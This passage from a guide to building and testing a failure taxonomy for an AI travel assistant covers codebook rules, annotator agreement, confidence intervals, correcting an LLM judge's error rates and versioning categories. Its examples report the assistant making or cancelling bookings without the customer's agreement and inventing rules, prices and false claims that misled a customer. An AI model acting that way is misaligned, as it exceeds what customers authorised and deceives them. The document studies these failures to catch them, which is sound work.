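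The company keeps the 34 groups in its database as a lower level. If a reorganisation or a new model changes who acts on a failure, the team can regroup the 34 without rereading everything.

### Write definitions around near misses

A clear example of a category helps people recognise other clear examples. Most disagreements are about cases near a border, so the codebook should include some that fall just outside. The company's entry for *Unconfirmed action* reads:

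> This category applies when the assistant makes, changes or cancels a booking without the customer agreeing to it in this conversation. "I suppose I should cancel" is not agreement. If the customer agrees because the assistant gave false information, annotators label the false information instead.

Under this rule, the refund conversation is not an *Unconfirmed action* because the customer agreed to cancel, even though she wouldn't have if she had known the real terms. Some readers will disagree with this decision, and the company could have chosen the other one. The rates will be comparable as long as everyone follows the same rule.

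The best source of near misses is a record of which categories people confuse. During AdaMAST's agreement gate, the models build a shared file of decision rules, standard examples and pairs of categories they tend to mix up. A human team could keep the same kind of file in a spreadsheet, adding a row whenever two people disagree.

### Allow several labels and keep "Other" readable

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, where each object has exactly one characteristic in every dimension. If each category is a separate yes-or-no question, a transcript with both an invented policy and a false claim about an email still fits this definition, because it has one answer to each of the nine questions. Nobody has to decide which failure is the "real" one.

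Some studies ask for a single label per failed run. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), an LLM judge chooses a primary category, defined as the failure most responsible for the error. This is reasonable when a team wants to assign each failed run to one repair, but it undercounts failures that usually occur alongside a worse one. When a report needs a single label, the codebook should state the rule for choosing it.

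The same study's "other" category covers both planning failures that its taxonomy doesn't include and errors in carrying out a plan, so a large count would not show which of the two had increased.

The travel company therefore asks anyone who chooses "Other" to describe the failure in a text field and select a reason: nothing fits, several categories fit and the rules don't settle it, or the fault was in the test or the logging. It reviews the entries when any of these happens:

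- "Other" exceeds 5% of transcripts.
- Three entries seem to describe the same behaviour.
- A single entry has high severity.

"Other" is at 4.3%, below the first threshold of 5%. That threshold is arbitrary, but choosing it beforehand prevents the team from deciding each month that "Other" is still too small to read. The last condition matters more, because one severe failure in 300 transcripts would not reach 5%.

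### Test the codebook on people who didn't write it

Two employees from another department now label 60 transcripts with only the codebook to guide them. The team chose these transcripts to include plenty of the rarer categories, so the results describe the codebook and not the rates. For two of the categories they are:

| | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
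| Unsupported terms | 18 | 7 | 35 | 0.75 |
| Ignored condition | 6 | 14 | 40 | 0.32 |

The two employees agreed on only 6 of the 20 transcripts that either of them flagged as *Ignored condition*. In 11 of the 14 disputes, the assistant had asked about a condition the customer had already stated, such as a ground-floor room. One employee counted this as ignoring the condition, and the other labelled it *Repeated question*. The team adds a rule that a condition counts as ignored only if the assistant acts or answers without it.

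The team then tests the new wording on fresh transcripts, with two other people if possible.

Beesetty's experience suggests that people who test a codebook should see the whole transcript and have an "unclear" option, with some explanation of when to use it. The reviewers and the judge disagreed on whether an answer was correct in only four cases, all involving a text that broke off early. In two of them, the reviewers had received shortened copies without the final answer. The first round of reviewers had an "unclear" option but never used it in 179 judgements, while the second round used it 21 times.

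Sixty transcripts are enough to reveal a bad definition but too few to measure agreement precisely. Even with 121 solutions, the 95% interval for the kappa between Beesetty's two rounds of reviewers ran from 0.51 to 0.79.

### Put an interval on every rate

The company found 12 unconfirmed actions in 300 transcripts, which is 4%. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which works better for rare events than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors":

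$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.04$, $n = 300$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval is 2.3% to 6.9%. This assumes a random sample and correct labels. It doesn't account for a vague definition or a reader who misses half the cases, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Suppose the company adds the confirmation step and finds 5 unconfirmed actions in 300 new transcripts, or 1.7%. The rate seems to have fallen by more than half, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if nothing had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, the company would need roughly 1,100 transcripts from each version.

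Testing a fix only on old failures doesn't show whether the new version is better overall. Liu and colleagues designed a two-agent system in response to their taxonomy, and it solved 24 of 108 tasks that the original agent had failed. But the original agent might have solved some of them on a second attempt, and the test can't show whether the new system fails tasks that the original solved. The travel company therefore draws a new random sample for each version.

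### Correct for the judge's errors

Reading more than 2,000 transcripts is a lot of work, so the company decides to use an LLM judge and first tests it on the 300 transcripts that people have labelled. For *Unsupported terms*, the judge flags 16 of the 20 real cases, a sensitivity of 0.80. It clears 266 of the other 280 transcripts, a specificity of 0.95.

The judge then reads 3,000 transcripts from the new version and flags 300, or 10%. People had found *Unsupported terms* in 6.7% of the old version's transcripts, so the new version appears to be worse. But the judge's rate includes its mistakes, and the company can correct for these:

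$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.75} = 6.7\%$$

The new version is about as bad as the old one. Counting transcripts gives the same result. If 200 of the 3,000 transcripts are real cases, the judge flags 160 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 2,800, which is 140, so nearly half of its 300 flags are wrong.

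The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions. This may be false if the new version phrases its inventions more cautiously, so people should label some of the new transcripts too. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct.

Finally, the company has only estimated the two error rates. With 14 false flags in 280 transcripts, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.97, and that range alone moves the corrected rate from about 2.8% to 9.1%. Reading another few thousand transcripts with the judge would hardly narrow the range. The company would gain more from having people check a few hundred more transcripts that don't contain the failure.

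### Version the taxonomy and map old categories to new

Categories will change as the assistant does, so the travel company records the reason for each change and stores the version of the taxonomy and of any judge with every label. Instructions for building taxonomies also need new versions. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) revised the guidance for Nickerson and colleagues' method after eight years.

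Six months later, the company finds that invented prices and invented rules need different repairs, and splits *Unsupported terms* in two. It relabels the 20 old cases and gets:

| New category | Old category | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | Unsupported terms | 14 |
| Invented price | Unsupported terms | 9 |
| Both | Unsupported terms | 3 |

The two new counts add up to 23 rather than 20 because three transcripts contain both failures. To continue the old series, the company has to count transcripts with either failure (14 + 9 − 3 = 20), which it can do only if it has kept the labels for each transcript and not just monthly totals. It can't split an old count of 20 into the two new categories without relabelling, because the count doesn't show how many cases involved prices.

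Some changes do more than split an existing mode. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* maps its modes to MAST's in a table that it describes as many-to-one and approximate. Two of its modes have MAST's *Disobey task specification* as their nearest match. One is a sharper version of that mode, and the other changes its meaning. Three of MAST's modes, including *Step repetition*, have no counterpart because they depend on the agents sharing a process.

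A mapping should record such differences. If a new category is only the nearest match to an old one, the company shouldn't join their rates in a single line on a chart. It can instead relabel a random sample of old transcripts with the new codebook and start the new series with the rates from that sample.
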